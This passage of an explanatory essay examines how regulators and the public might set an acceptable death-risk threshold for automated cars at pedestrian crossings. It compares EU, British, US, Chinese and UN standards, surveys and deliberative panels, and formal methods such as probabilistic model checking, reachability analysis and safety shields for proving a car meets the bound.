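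Someone who crosses in front of automated cars ten times a day does so 3,650 times a year. If θ is 2.5 in a million and one close encounter in 5,000 is fatal, their risk of death is at most 1.8 in a million a year. This falls in the middle band, well under the British limit but slightly above the acceptable level. A school crossing attendant who steps out 50 times a day would face a risk of up to nine in a million a year. Limits on each person's yearly risk protect heavily exposed people, whom an hourly rate for the fleet does not account for.

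The upper British limit of one in 10,000 a year is a poor fit for cars, though. It was close to the average Briton's risk of dying on the roads in the 1980s. TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation, reports 1,538 road deaths in 2025, which is nearer one in 45,000. A threshold at the British limit would let automated cars alone impose more than four times the present risk from all traffic.

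### The European criterion

Only one of these figures comes from a regulation written for automated cars, the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It requires the maker to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The maker sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours, as an "indicative" criterion for bringing such systems to market. Makers may use another metric if they can justify it.

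The crossing example uses this figure. If every vehicle in the United States only just met it, about 12,000 people a year would die on American roads instead of 36,640. At one death per billion hours, about 120 would die.

The figure in the footnote has a weaker basis than its place in a regulation suggests. According to 2024 guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), it comes from aggregate EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. It does not account for careful and competent driving, which manufacturers are supposed to consider where data exist. The 10⁻⁷ is therefore another benchmark based on average driving. The JRC adds that manufacturers may allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

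The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the footnote unchanged. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Such a car must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path. At parking speeds a car can nearly always stop, so authorities can reasonably require it to complete every test without a collision. However, this pass mark applies only to tests and doesn't specify the probability of a collision outside them.

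### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, whoever creates a risk that falls between intolerable and broadly acceptable must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since 1949, the courts have read this as a duty to take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a better sensor would halve deaths at crossings, from 1 to 0.5 per 100 million hours of driving. A car that drives ten hours a day for five years covers 18,250 hours, so the sensor would save about 0.00009 lives per car. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, that benefit is worth about £180. The sensor is plainly required if it costs £100 and plainly not required if it costs £20,000. At £1,000, about five and a half times the benefit, the answer depends on what counts as gross disproportion, and there is no official ratio for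 that.

ALARP does not produce a θ, and a maker could not prove a car safe against it. Its advantage over a fixed limit is that it can require the maker to reduce risk further after the car has met the limit. When the price of the £1,000 sensor falls to £150, the maker has to fit it, even though θ has not changed.

### The candidates compared

The table applies the crossing formula to the main figures, with the same share, k and n each time. The American and British averages use 27.8 miles an hour. The last three rows are for the person who crosses ten times a day.

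| Candidate | Published figure | θ, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving as estimated by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 1 death per million hours | 25 |
| Average US driver, 2025 | 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 7.6 |
| Goodall's model driver | 33% fewer crashes than average | 5.1 |
| Average British driver, 2024 | 4.7 deaths per billion miles | 3.3 |
| EU indicative criterion | 1 death per 10 million hours | 2.5 |
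| Families for Safe Streets | 10 times safer than human drivers | 0.76 |
| Target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | 1 death per billion hours | 0.025 |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | 137 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million per person per year | 1.4 |
| US nuclear safety goal | about 1 in 2 million per person per year | 0.7 |

Most of the defensible candidates fall between about 0.7 and 8 in a million, a range that spans a factor of about 11. A tenfold error in k would move θ almost as much, so better data on how often close encounters are fatal would help about as much as further argument about the acceptable death rate.

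### What a high bar costs

A strict threshold can lead to more deaths if it keeps cars off the road that are safer than the drivers they would replace. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled many possible futures and compared releasing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting saved no lives in the long run in any future they examined, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

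A rough calculation shows why. Suppose automated cars do a tenth of American driving. If they are 10% safer than average, they save about 370 lives a year at the 2025 death toll. If they are 90% safer, they save about 3,300. If the safer version takes five more years to develop, waiting for it instead of releasing the 10% safer cars now would mean about 1,830 more deaths over those years. Early release may also make the safer version available sooner, because developers learn from the extra driving.

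The usual reply is that an early disaster could turn the public against the technology. In the same example, early release loses its whole advantage if the backlash delays the 90% safer car by about seven and a half months. Nobody can forecast such a delay, and the model can support either policy depending on the delay assumed.

Another objection is that nobody knows at release whether a car is 10% safer. Goodall cites a calculation that 100 cars would have to drive nonstop for 12.5 years, with no deaths, to show with 95% confidence that they merely match the average death rate. A car its maker believes is 10% safer might be 50% more dangerous. If such cars did a tenth of American driving, they would cause about 1,830 more deaths in one year, as many as early release was supposed to prevent in five.

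Stricter targets make this problem worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that testing a rate of one death per billion hours takes about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the software would mean starting again. They used this estimate to argue for mathematical models of safety. It also means that a regulator who demanded proof by mileage at that level would in practice ban the cars.

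Uncertainty is a better reason to start with a small fleet than to wait. If a fleet did a tenth of American driving, a regulator could detect a 50% excess in deaths within weeks, but by then the harm would be large. A fleet of 1,500 cars, the yearly limit on registrations per model in the EU's original scheme for driverless vehicles, would provide much less evidence but could do little damage. If each car drove ten hours a day, the fleet would cause about one death every two years at the EU's indicative fatality rate. With 20,000 cars, the same rate would mean one death every 50 days. A regulator could therefore begin with θ at 2.5 in a million and require a lower figure before each expansion.

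## Who chooses the threshold, and how

The crossing formula converts an accepted death rate into θ, but it doesn't specify who should decide what rate is acceptable. Engineers can work out the trade-offs of a given θ and whether a car meets it, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how many deaths a city should tolerate for quicker journeys. Researchers have tried to find out what the public would accept, while lawmakers have mostly avoided setting a number and required cars to drive as well as a careful person. The crossing figures are still illustrative.

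### Why θ is not an engineering quantity

The argument has four premises:

1. Any θ above zero allows some deaths.
2. A lower θ costs people something else they value, usually time.
3. No measurement can settle how much time a life is worth.
4. Many of the people at risk never agreed to it and gain little from it.

If all four hold, whoever sets θ needs authority over passengers and pedestrians alike, which technical skill does not confer.

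Some deaths will happen even if the cars meet the threshold. If the threshold θ is 2.5 in a million and one in 5,000 close encounters is fatal, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day could kill someone at a crossing about once every 27 years.

Lowering that figure makes passengers' journeys longer. If each car slows from 50 to 30 km/h for 50 metres at every occupied crossing, it loses 2.4 seconds each time, or 48 seconds in an hour with 20 such crossings. If this halves the deaths, it saves one life every 55 years. With one passenger per car, the fleet's passengers lose 133 hours a day, or about 2.7 million hours (300 years) for each life saved.

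The third premise is the most open to dispute, because economists do put a price on such exchanges. At the £2 million per life used in the earlier sensor example, slowing down is worthwhile only if passengers value their time at less than about 75p an hour. Few do, so a cost-benefit analyst would keep the higher speed. An opponent could answer that 2.4 seconds is trivial to each passenger and that no number of trivial delays is as bad as a death. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether small harms can be added up in this way, and crash tests cannot settle the question.

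Passengers consent to the risk of an automated car by getting in, while pedestrians can avoid it only by staying off the street. Nobody asked pedestrians about human drivers either, so their lack of consent is an objection to automated cars only if the cars raise the risk to them. The engineer Phil Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent riders but triple the risk to poorer people on foot. Tripling the 7,522 American pedestrian deaths in 2022 would give about 22,600 deaths a year. That is still far below today's total of about 40,000 US traffic deaths, but the people who died would not be the ones who benefited.

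The amount of driving matters too. Koopman warns that cheap robotaxi rides could add traffic and draw people away from safer public transport, and therefore prefers to measure deaths per head of population rather than per mile. If cars became 20% safer per mile and people travelled 30% further, deaths would rise by 4%. A reader of the essay objected that the extra trips are worth something to those who make them, and that society would not accept a strictly enforced limit of 40 miles an hour on interstate highways, although it would also cut crashes. Both points seem right, so somebody also has to decide how much mobility is worth.

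### Can the public judge one in a million?

Engineers often argue that most people cannot tell one in a million from one in ten million, so asking them to choose a threshold would only measure their fears. Psychological research from the 1970s and 1980s gives this some support. It found that people consistently exaggerate risks that seem new, artificial, catastrophic or beyond their control. Driverless cars are new and artificial, and their passengers do not control them.

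Part of the difficulty is how researchers phrase the question. If θ were 25 in a million, the fleet of 1,000 cars would cause a crossing death about every 2.7 years. The interval would be about 27 years at 2.5 in a million and 270 years at 0.25 in a million. Most adults can compare those intervals. Experts also make mistakes with small probabilities. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took an aviation limit for a single kind of failure and applied it to a whole car.

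Some of what looks like exaggeration may be a preference. By one estimate, British train operators are willing to spend tens of millions of pounds for each life saved, many times the £2 million in the sensor example. Train passengers have handed control to a company, which may explain a gap that would otherwise look inconsistent. Robotaxi passengers have done the same, and may reasonably want a stricter limit than they apply to their own driving, even if they estimate the risks correctly.

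The engineers' reply therefore supports a division of work in which engineers explain the likely results of each threshold and people without their expertise choose one. Similarly, a patient who cannot read a scan can still decide whether to have an operation if the doctor explains the likely results of each choice.

### Surveys

A survey is the quickest way to ask the public. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of various frequencies. Each person judged either self-driving or human-driven cars, not both. The researchers then fitted a curve linking the frequency of the risk to the share of people who accepted it.

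The survey's curves gave two criteria. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the risk to be tolerable. The risk had to be about 100 times lower than the present one to be broadly acceptable, which is what half of the respondents hoped for. The average American driver's death rate gave a θ of 7.6 in a million, so the tolerable level is a θ of 1.5 to 1.9 in a million and the broadly acceptable level is 0.076 in a million. The two thresholds therefore differ by a factor of at least 20, though both come from the same survey.

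A survey answer also means little if the question doesn't state the unit of exposure, because respondents could have had different units in mind. Suppose half of them accept a risk of 5 in 10 million. If they meant close encounters per crossing, θ is 0.5 in a million. If they meant their own risk of death in a year, θ is about 0.7 in a million for a person who crosses ten times a day. If they meant deaths per hour of driving, the crossing formula gives 12.5 in a million.

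Whoever sets the limit must also choose how many people have to accept it. Liu, Yang and Xu found that acceptance follows the logarithm of the risk, so each tenfold cut wins over roughly the same number of people. Suppose each cut wins over 15 in every 100, and half accept a risk of one in a million. Then 65% accept one in 10 million and 80% accept one in 100 million. A government that wanted 80% of the public to agree would need a limit 100 times stricter than one that wanted half. Half is harder to defend here than in an election, because the people who reject the risk cannot avoid it.

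In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) examine why people demand more safety from autonomous vehicles than a comparison with the average driver would justify. They attribute this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Drivers who think they crash half as often as average will see a car that is 20% safer than average as 60% more dangerous than their own driving, so it makes sense for them to turn it down.

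Drivers who believe they are safer than average are not always wrong. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 11, the average is two, and nine of the ten are safer than average. Goodall's figures also support this, since model drivers crash 33% less than the average. A careful driver would therefore need some of the extra safety that people ask for just to be as safe in an automated vehicle as when driving.

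In an earlier paper (2017), the same three researchers suggested calming the public with information about actual risk levels and with "fear placebos", visible gestures that reassure people without changing the risk much. Information is a fair way to correct a mistaken belief, but pedestrians who want a lower θ are poorly served by a placebo, because it barely changes their risk.

Another weakness of surveys is that respondents do not bear the consequences of a strict answer. Someone who asks for a car 100 times safer does not have to wait for it or sit in slower traffic, and does not see the people whom human drivers kill in the meantime. Respondents also tend to picture themselves as passengers. Researchers could ask them to answer as pedestrians and state the delay that comes with each level of safety, but people would then answer hastily because the questions would be long.

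### Interviews and public dialogues

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers on a British project called Driverless Futures? held 50 interviews with developers, academics and policymakers in Britain, the United States and Europe, each lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

The insiders disagreed about the purpose of a safety figure. One AI researcher expected self-driving cars to become three, then five, then ten times safer than human drivers, after which governments would make them compulsory. Another thought the average would mean little to a parent whose child had been run over. A safety engineer distrusted any single probability for a system whose design nobody fully understood. One software developer described the engineer's job as giving society a "knob" that trades safety against efficiency, and explaining what it does. Engineers who hold this view already accept that someone else sets θ, although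 another interviewee thought the public would have no use for the details.

These conversations are good evidence of how developers think, but we can infer little from them about what everyone else would accept. All the interviewees had a professional interest in the technology, and they spoke before robotaxis were a familiar sight in any city.

The British government had already held a broader exercise in 2018 and 2019. The Department for Transport and Sciencewise, a programme that helps officials consult the public, brought together 150 people in five places over three weekends. Organisers recruited them to reflect the population, and visiting experts answered their questions.

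Participants' support depended on proof that the cars were safe and secure, benefits that reached everyone, clear rules on who was accountable, and new bodies to regulate the industry. They also wanted people to stay in control of their transport. One woman asked how she could be safe in a shared driverless ride late at night, a danger that a limit on close encounters does not cover. Another participant accepted that people would learn from accidents but did not want those accidents to involve their own family.

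Several participants in public dialogues identified the kinds of problems that developers spend years collecting. One man said that his wife's guide dog and a delivery robot had confused each other when they met in Milton Keynes. An engineer listing the possible human responses at a crossing might not have thought of a guide dog that stops for a robot. Public dialogues could therefore help define the set of responses as well as the limit.

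The participants did not produce a limit, however. They left "proven to be safe" undefined, and θ is supposed to replace that phrase with something definite. Hardly any of them could have ridden in the cars they were discussing, and people willing to give up three weekends to talk about transport may differ from other people.

### Deliberative panels

Organisers of a deliberative panel choose members by lottery, give them evidence and time to question experts on both sides, and ask them to vote on a recommendation. Ireland used such a panel, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, before its 2018 referendum on abortion. This is one way to hold the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

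In the crossing example, a panel could weigh the deaths and delays worked out earlier for cars that keep to 50 km/h and cars that slow to 30 past occupied kerbs. Unlike people answering an online questionnaire, panel members could ask how certain those figures are, hear from a bus driver or a blind pedestrian, and propose a third policy, such as slowing only near schools.

A random panel of 50 people has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, so organisers have to reserve places for people with an unusual exposure to the risk. Children cannot serve on the panel. If 30 members vote for a policy and 20 against, the margin of error on the 60% is about 14 percentage points. A second panel might easily vote the other way, so the members' reasons are probably more useful than the vote count.

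The organisers also strongly influence the result, because they choose the experts and write the options. A panel that hears only about lives saved will choose differently from one that also hears about who dies. A government can also ignore the panel's recommendation. It should at least promise in advance to adopt the recommended θ or explain publicly why it chose another.

### What lawmakers have chosen

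No legislature has set a threshold by any of these methods. Most existing and upcoming rules describe a driver whose performance the car must match.

| Rules | Required level of safety | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, GB 44721-2026 | That of a qualified and attentive human driver | Issued; takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| UN rules on automated driving systems | No unreasonable risk, and at least a competent and careful human driver | Approved in June; one of the two texts is open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
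| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least that of careful and competent human drivers, with safer roads overall | Passed; a statement of safety principles supplies the detail |
| US, rulemaking 2127-AM99 | None yet | No proposed text |

China issued its standard on 30 July 2026. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), the system must be as safe as an attentive, qualified person doing the same driving, and must avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. The standard covers cars that can hand control back to a person and cars that drive themselves within designated areas. Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* reports that makers must run simulation, field and road tests. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice from March, lists an assessment of the maker's safety case among the checks.

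If the attentive driver resembles Goodall's model driver, this level corresponds to a θ of about 5 in a million. Nine Chinese government agencies set a higher aim in a plan they issued in September, which calls for automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, 2026). The standard does not specify a probability for its level, and neither does the plan as reported there.

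The UN forum approved two texts because countries certify vehicles differently. Some approve each model before sale, and others, including the United States, let makers certify their own. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and match a competent and careful driver. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the draft prescribes no "single, bright-line performance metric".

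The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without them. The transport secretary writes the principles after consulting bodies that represent businesses, road users and road safety, and lays them before Parliament. Of the four procedures, this one comes closest to a public decision about acceptable risk, though the consultation is of organised groups and need not produce a number.

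The United States has not yet chosen a threshold. The federal rulemaking agenda for 2026 includes item 2127-AM99, on how to assess the performance of automated driving. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes the item as seeking "behavioral competencies" with objective, repeatable tests, along with metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. If a rate appears, it will most likely be among those metrics. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends, but Sidley's lawyers doubt that the agency will finish by then.

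A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet existing American standards can apply for an exemption. One legal ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply, but the law sets no numerical threshold for this comparison.

Few members of the public took part in these choices. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes the UN forum as bringing together dozens of countries, carmakers and large technology companies. NHTSA invited comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It asked about technical merit, conflicts with American standards, the effect on innovation, and supporting data, but not about how much risk people would accept.

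### Why the laws name a driver

Only the EU's rules contain a figure, in a footnote that calls one death per 10 million hours "indicative". Lawmakers have practical reasons for using a driver as the standard instead of a number. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. A manufacturer can know that a car stopped for a dummy on a test track, but before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer can only estimate that its rate of close encounters is below 2.5 in a million.

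NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says that under US law any federal standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with tests that let the maker ensure compliance. A probability limit is objective enough, but checking it takes millions of crossings, so the test is hard to call practicable.

Courts are also used to the careful-driver standard. A judge can ask what a careful driver would have done in a particular crash, but a rate of 2.5 in a million does not show whether that crash was wrongful. A minister who approves a numerical limit is also, in effect, accepting a number of deaths, which is probably the reason officials mention least for avoiding such limits.

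The trouble is that the careful driver is not a specific person. On 31 May 2026 the British government proposed new wording for the guidance to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" level. They could use a reference driver (a model of a person with set reactions) or look at the car's behaviour.

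The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres a second. A reference driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 17 metres to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. A car that does the same passes. Under the behavioural approach, an assessor might fail it because a careful driver would have slowed to 8 metres a second on seeing someone at the kerb, and could then have stopped in 12.6 metres with the same reaction time and braking.

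Koopman criticizes a Waymo reference model because it covers a driver's response only once a conflict is visible. Koopman argues that a better model would also account for whether the car had already slowed down for a chaotic pedestrian scene. That seems right, since much of careful driving is slowing down before anything has happened.

A driver standard therefore leaves the choice of θ to whoever defines the driver, who may well be the manufacturer. It also works poorly for rare failures. Software that badly misjudges one crossing in 100,000 would seem to meet the standard in any affordable set of track tests, even though its failure rate is four times a θ of 2.5 in a million.

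The phrase "free from unreasonable risk" is at least as open to interpretation. Koopman observes that American regulators usually apply this standard through recalls, which need an identifiable defect. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads would be more dangerous than they are today, when such drivers are a small minority, but there might be no defect to recall. The UN drafters avoided this problem by adding a second requirement based on a competent driver.

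The wording of the international rules may still change. In November 2026, seven parties to the UN forum, including China, the EU and the United States, asked for authority to prepare amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. Regulators who want a numerical threshold in the rules could propose one during the drafting.

### When the deaths fall on one group

Even a number that everyone agreed on could permit an outcome that almost nobody would accept. Koopman's main thought experiment supposes that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that had just run red lights. Koopman does not expect this to happen, and uses it only to test the claim that fewer deaths overall are enough.

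Cars four times as safe as human drivers would be a great success by the usual measure, but Koopman expects the public to see "lawbreaking robotaxis kill 10,000 school children" and ignore the 30,000 lives saved. Those 10,000 deaths would exceed the number of pedestrians of all ages who now die on American roads each year.

The example combines two wrongs that can occur separately. If the cars still sped and ran red lights but their victims were a cross-section of the population, people would be angry at the recklessness, and a careful-driver standard would catch it. If the cars obeyed every law but detected small children slightly less reliably than adults, no single crash would look reckless, and the cars might pass every test a careful driver would pass. Only a count of deaths by age would reveal the problem. This milder case is more worrying because neither a limit on the overall rate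 nor a careful-driver standard would exclude it.

Koopman's reasoning is mostly a prediction about what the public will tolerate, not yet a moral argument. A defender of the overall number can reply that the 30,000 people who would otherwise have died also have parents, and that their claims are no weaker because nobody can name them. This reply counts against banning the cars outright, but less against requiring the maker to fix them, since nothing in the example suggests that saving the 30,000 depends on killing the children.

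Koopman rejects weighting the deaths in a single total, for example by counting a child's death two or three times, because any set of weights still lets one group's gains cancel another's losses. A large enough improvement in passenger safety could offset an increase in pedestrian deaths.

The alternative is "satisficing", an idea from the economist Herbert Simon in which decision-makers set a minimum for each thing that matters and a design has to meet all of them. Koopman compares this to air and water in a sealed room, where extra air does not help someone who has run out of water. The minimums include average harm no worse than that of comparable human drivers, crash avoidance as good as a competent professional's, no substantial rise in risk for any identifiable group, and obedience to traffic law except where circumstances justify a deviation. Once a car meets every minimum, Koopman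 sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

### Limits for each group and place

For the crossing guarantee, this means setting several thresholds. Suppose 2% of crossings are outside schools, and the car's chance of a close encounter is 1 in a million at an ordinary crossing and 60 in a million at one outside a school.

| Crossings | Share | Chance per crossing, in millionths | Close encounters a year, fleet of 1,000 |
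|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 1 | 72 |
| Outside schools | 2% | 60 | 88 |
| All | 100% | 2.2 | 159 |

The average chance of a close encounter is 2.2 in a million, so the car meets an overall limit θ of 2.5 in a million. But more than half of its close encounters happen at one crossing in 50, where the chance is 24 times the limit, so the car fails if the regulator applies the limit separately to each kind of place. The limit outside schools should arguably be stricter still. If a close encounter is twice as likely to kill a child as an adult, θ must fall to 1.25 in a million to give children the same protection as adults.

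Limits by place are easier to apply than limits by group, because a car's map shows when it is near a school, while a person's age is harder to judge from a camera image. But children also cross elsewhere, so a regulator could require makers to sort recorded close encounters by the age and mobility of the person involved, and could then compare the rate for each group with the rate for human drivers.

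Every added limit needs its own evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.5 in a million takes about 1.2 million crossings without a close encounter. The fleet covers that many in six days overall, but it needs 300 days at crossings outside schools, and longer if only school hours count. For wheelchair users outside schools, it might take decades. Regulators therefore have to stop dividing the population at some point, and deciding where to stop is another choice about whose risk counts. Limits on each person's yearly risk would still protect people who fit no category.

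The more serious objection is that a car that would save many lives stays off the road if it fails any one limit. A regulator could avoid this by restricting the car's operating domain, keeping it away from schools at the start and end of the day and letting it serve the rest of the city, where its chance of a close encounter is 1 in a million. This protects the children only if the drivers who pass the school instead are safer there than the car. The ban lowers the children's risk if human drivers have 10 close encounters per million crossings, but raises it if they have 80, even though the car breaks the limit.

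## Proving that a vehicle meets the bound

Once someone has chosen θ, the maker has to show that its car stays within that limit. A mathematical proof can cover every response in the stated set, including those too rare to turn up in a test drive. Engineers can prove such a bound for a small model of a crossing but not yet for a complete car, so most proofs concern a simpler program that supervises the driving software. The crossing figures are again illustrative, with θ at 2.5 in a million per crossing.

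### Working backwards from the end

Engineers can find the worst case by modelling the crossing as a Markov decision process in which the pedestrian, not the car, chooses the action at each step. The car's driving policy is fixed, so the probabilities of moving from one state to the next account for its behaviour, including its chance of failing to see someone.

Suppose the encounter lasts two steps. In the first, the pedestrian waits or steps out. If they step out, the car sees them and brakes, unless its sensors miss them, which happens 4 times in a million. The table gives the chance of a close encounter in the second step, which depends on what the pedestrian does next.

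| After the first step | Milder choice | More dangerous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the kerb | Stays: 0 | Steps out late: 1 in a million |
| On the road, car braking | Walks on: 0.2 in a million | Freezes: 1 in a million |
| On the road, car not braking | Walks on: 1 in 10 | Freezes: 1 in 2 |

The calculation starts at the end and always assumes the more dangerous choice. It then moves back to the first step. A pedestrian who waits faces a risk of 1 in a million. For a pedestrian who steps out, the risk is:

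0.999996 × 1 in a million + 4 in a million × ½ ≈ 3 in a million

The worst case is the larger of the two, 3 in a million, so the car fails. Two thirds of that risk comes from missed detections. If the maker halves them, the worst case falls to 2 in a million and the car passes.

With more steps, the same rule applies at each one:

V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, t + 1)

V(s, t) is the highest chance of a close encounter starting from state s at step t. The pedestrian's action is a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next. The sum runs over every possible next state. V is 1 once a close encounter has happened and 0 if the crossing ends without one.

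A pedestrian with three choices at each of 80 steps has about 10³⁸ possible action sequences, but the backward method computes only three sums per state at each step. It picks the worst action separately in each state, so the result also covers pedestrians who react to the car.

### The logic and the tools

Engineers write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a notation for how likely events are over time. The crossing requirement is P≤θ [F close], where F means "eventually" and "close" marks the states that count as close encounters. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses the query P=? [F "collision_static"] to compute the probability that a vehicle hits a stationary obstacle. If the model includes choices, the maximum probability over all strategies must stay within the upper limit, as defined in *Reusable LLM-Based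 Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026). In that paper's example, a software agent has to avoid a moving obstacle with a probability of only 0.7.

Programs called probabilistic model checkers do the calculation. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, name PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the established ones. Researchers have used this approach on models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states, and the regular structure of such protocols helped. Kwiatkowska and colleagues add that the analysis can take a lot of computation when probabilities are very low, as they are here.

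A model of a street quickly becomes too large for these tools. Suppose the model records the car's position every 10 centimetres over 50 metres, 28 car speeds, the pedestrian's position on a 10-centimetre grid covering an area 5 metres by 5 metres, and 20 combinations of walking speed and direction. The model then has 700 million states. Adding a second pedestrian multiplies the number of states by 50,000, to 35 trillion, thousands of times the size of the Bluetooth models.

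### A checker around the driving network

Even the model with 35 trillion states leaves out the driving software. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands, so a proof has to cover the network's output for every possible image.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for networks that only steered a simulated car at a constant 20 miles an hour. Their method, bound propagation, takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the steering cannot leave. Larger networks need more computation, so they trained small networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 artificial neurons, to imitate larger ones. Each case took a few minutes on one graphics processor and covered every blend between a clear image and one in fog, darkness or low sun.

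For one network trained only in clear weather, the calculated steering drift was within the limit in full fog but just over it at about 40% of full fog strength, so checking the drift only in full fog would have missed the violation. Yet the car left its lane on every lap in full fog, which makes the drift limit an imperfect guide to lane-keeping. The method also doesn't calculate a probability, and the roads had no pedestrians.

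The usual alternative is to leave the network unverified and prove something about a much simpler program that checks its commands. *AutoAgent0* (2026) has this structure: a verifier checks the paths that a driving model proposes, and a recovery policy takes over if the verifier rejects them all. A safety proof for such a design needs three facts:

1. At the start, the car has a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, that avoids a close encounter whatever the pedestrian does.
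2. The checker passes a command only if the car will still have a fallback afterwards.
3. If the checker rejects a command, the car carries out the fallback it already has.

The car then always has a safe manoeuvre available, even if the network's commands are nonsense. At 10 metres a second, with the half-second reaction time and the braking assumed earlier, the car needs 12.1 metres to stop. Suppose it is 14 metres from an occupied crossing and the network commands it to hold its speed for a tenth of a second. That would leave 13 metres, so the checker allows the command. At 13 metres the same command would leave only 12, so the checker rejects it and the car brakes.

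The proof no longer depends on the network, but it still depends on the brakes, the checker's code and the sensors the checker uses to locate the pedestrian.

### Reachability with a fallback manoeuvre

Engineers can use backward reachability analysis to find the states from which the car can still avoid a collision. The analysis starts from collisions and finds every state from which the other road user could force one, whatever the car did. The forward reachable sets described earlier cover everywhere a person could get to, as if the car could not respond. Backward analysis allows for the car's reactions, so it rules out fewer manoeuvres.

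Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) tried this in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, using a full-size experimental car that had to swap lanes with a car beside it. They described the cars' relative motion with seven quantities and covered the possible values with a grid of about 10 million points. The calculation took 16 hours on an eight-core processor. On the road, the car looked up the stored answers and updated its controls 100 times a second.

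Earlier controllers of this kind switched to the single best avoidance manoeuvre when danger was near. Leung and colleagues instead let the car choose, from all the safe commands, the one closest to its planned path. When the other driver swerved carelessly, a controller without the safety rule did not react, and a switching controller took the car far outside its lane. The new controller reacted but moved the car less than the switching controller did.

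The other car was either virtual, steered by a person with a joystick, or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the work, added a wall at the edge of the road so that the car could not avoid one collision by causing another.

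In the mathematical model, a car that can avoid a collision at the start is guaranteed to avoid one whatever the other driver does, provided that both cars have the same limits on power, steering and grip. The guarantee is weaker on the real car because the software can relax the safety rule when no command satisfies every constraint, and because the grid points are 2.5 metres apart lengthways, which is coarse for a limit on close encounters.

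The method also scales badly. A second road user might add four more quantities, and with nine values for each, the 16-hour calculation would take about 12 years on the same processor.

### Shields that override risky commands

A probabilistic shield accepts some risk and overrides a command only when the chance of a collision is too high. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, built one for a car that parks itself among pedestrians. A tool called TEMPEST calculates in advance which commands are safe in each state, and the car consults the resulting table as it drives. The shield allows command a in state s if:

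P(avoid | s, a) ≥ λ × P(avoid | s)

The left side is the best chance of avoiding a collision over a set number of steps if the car starts with command a. The right side is the best chance with any command, multiplied by a number λ between 0 and 1.

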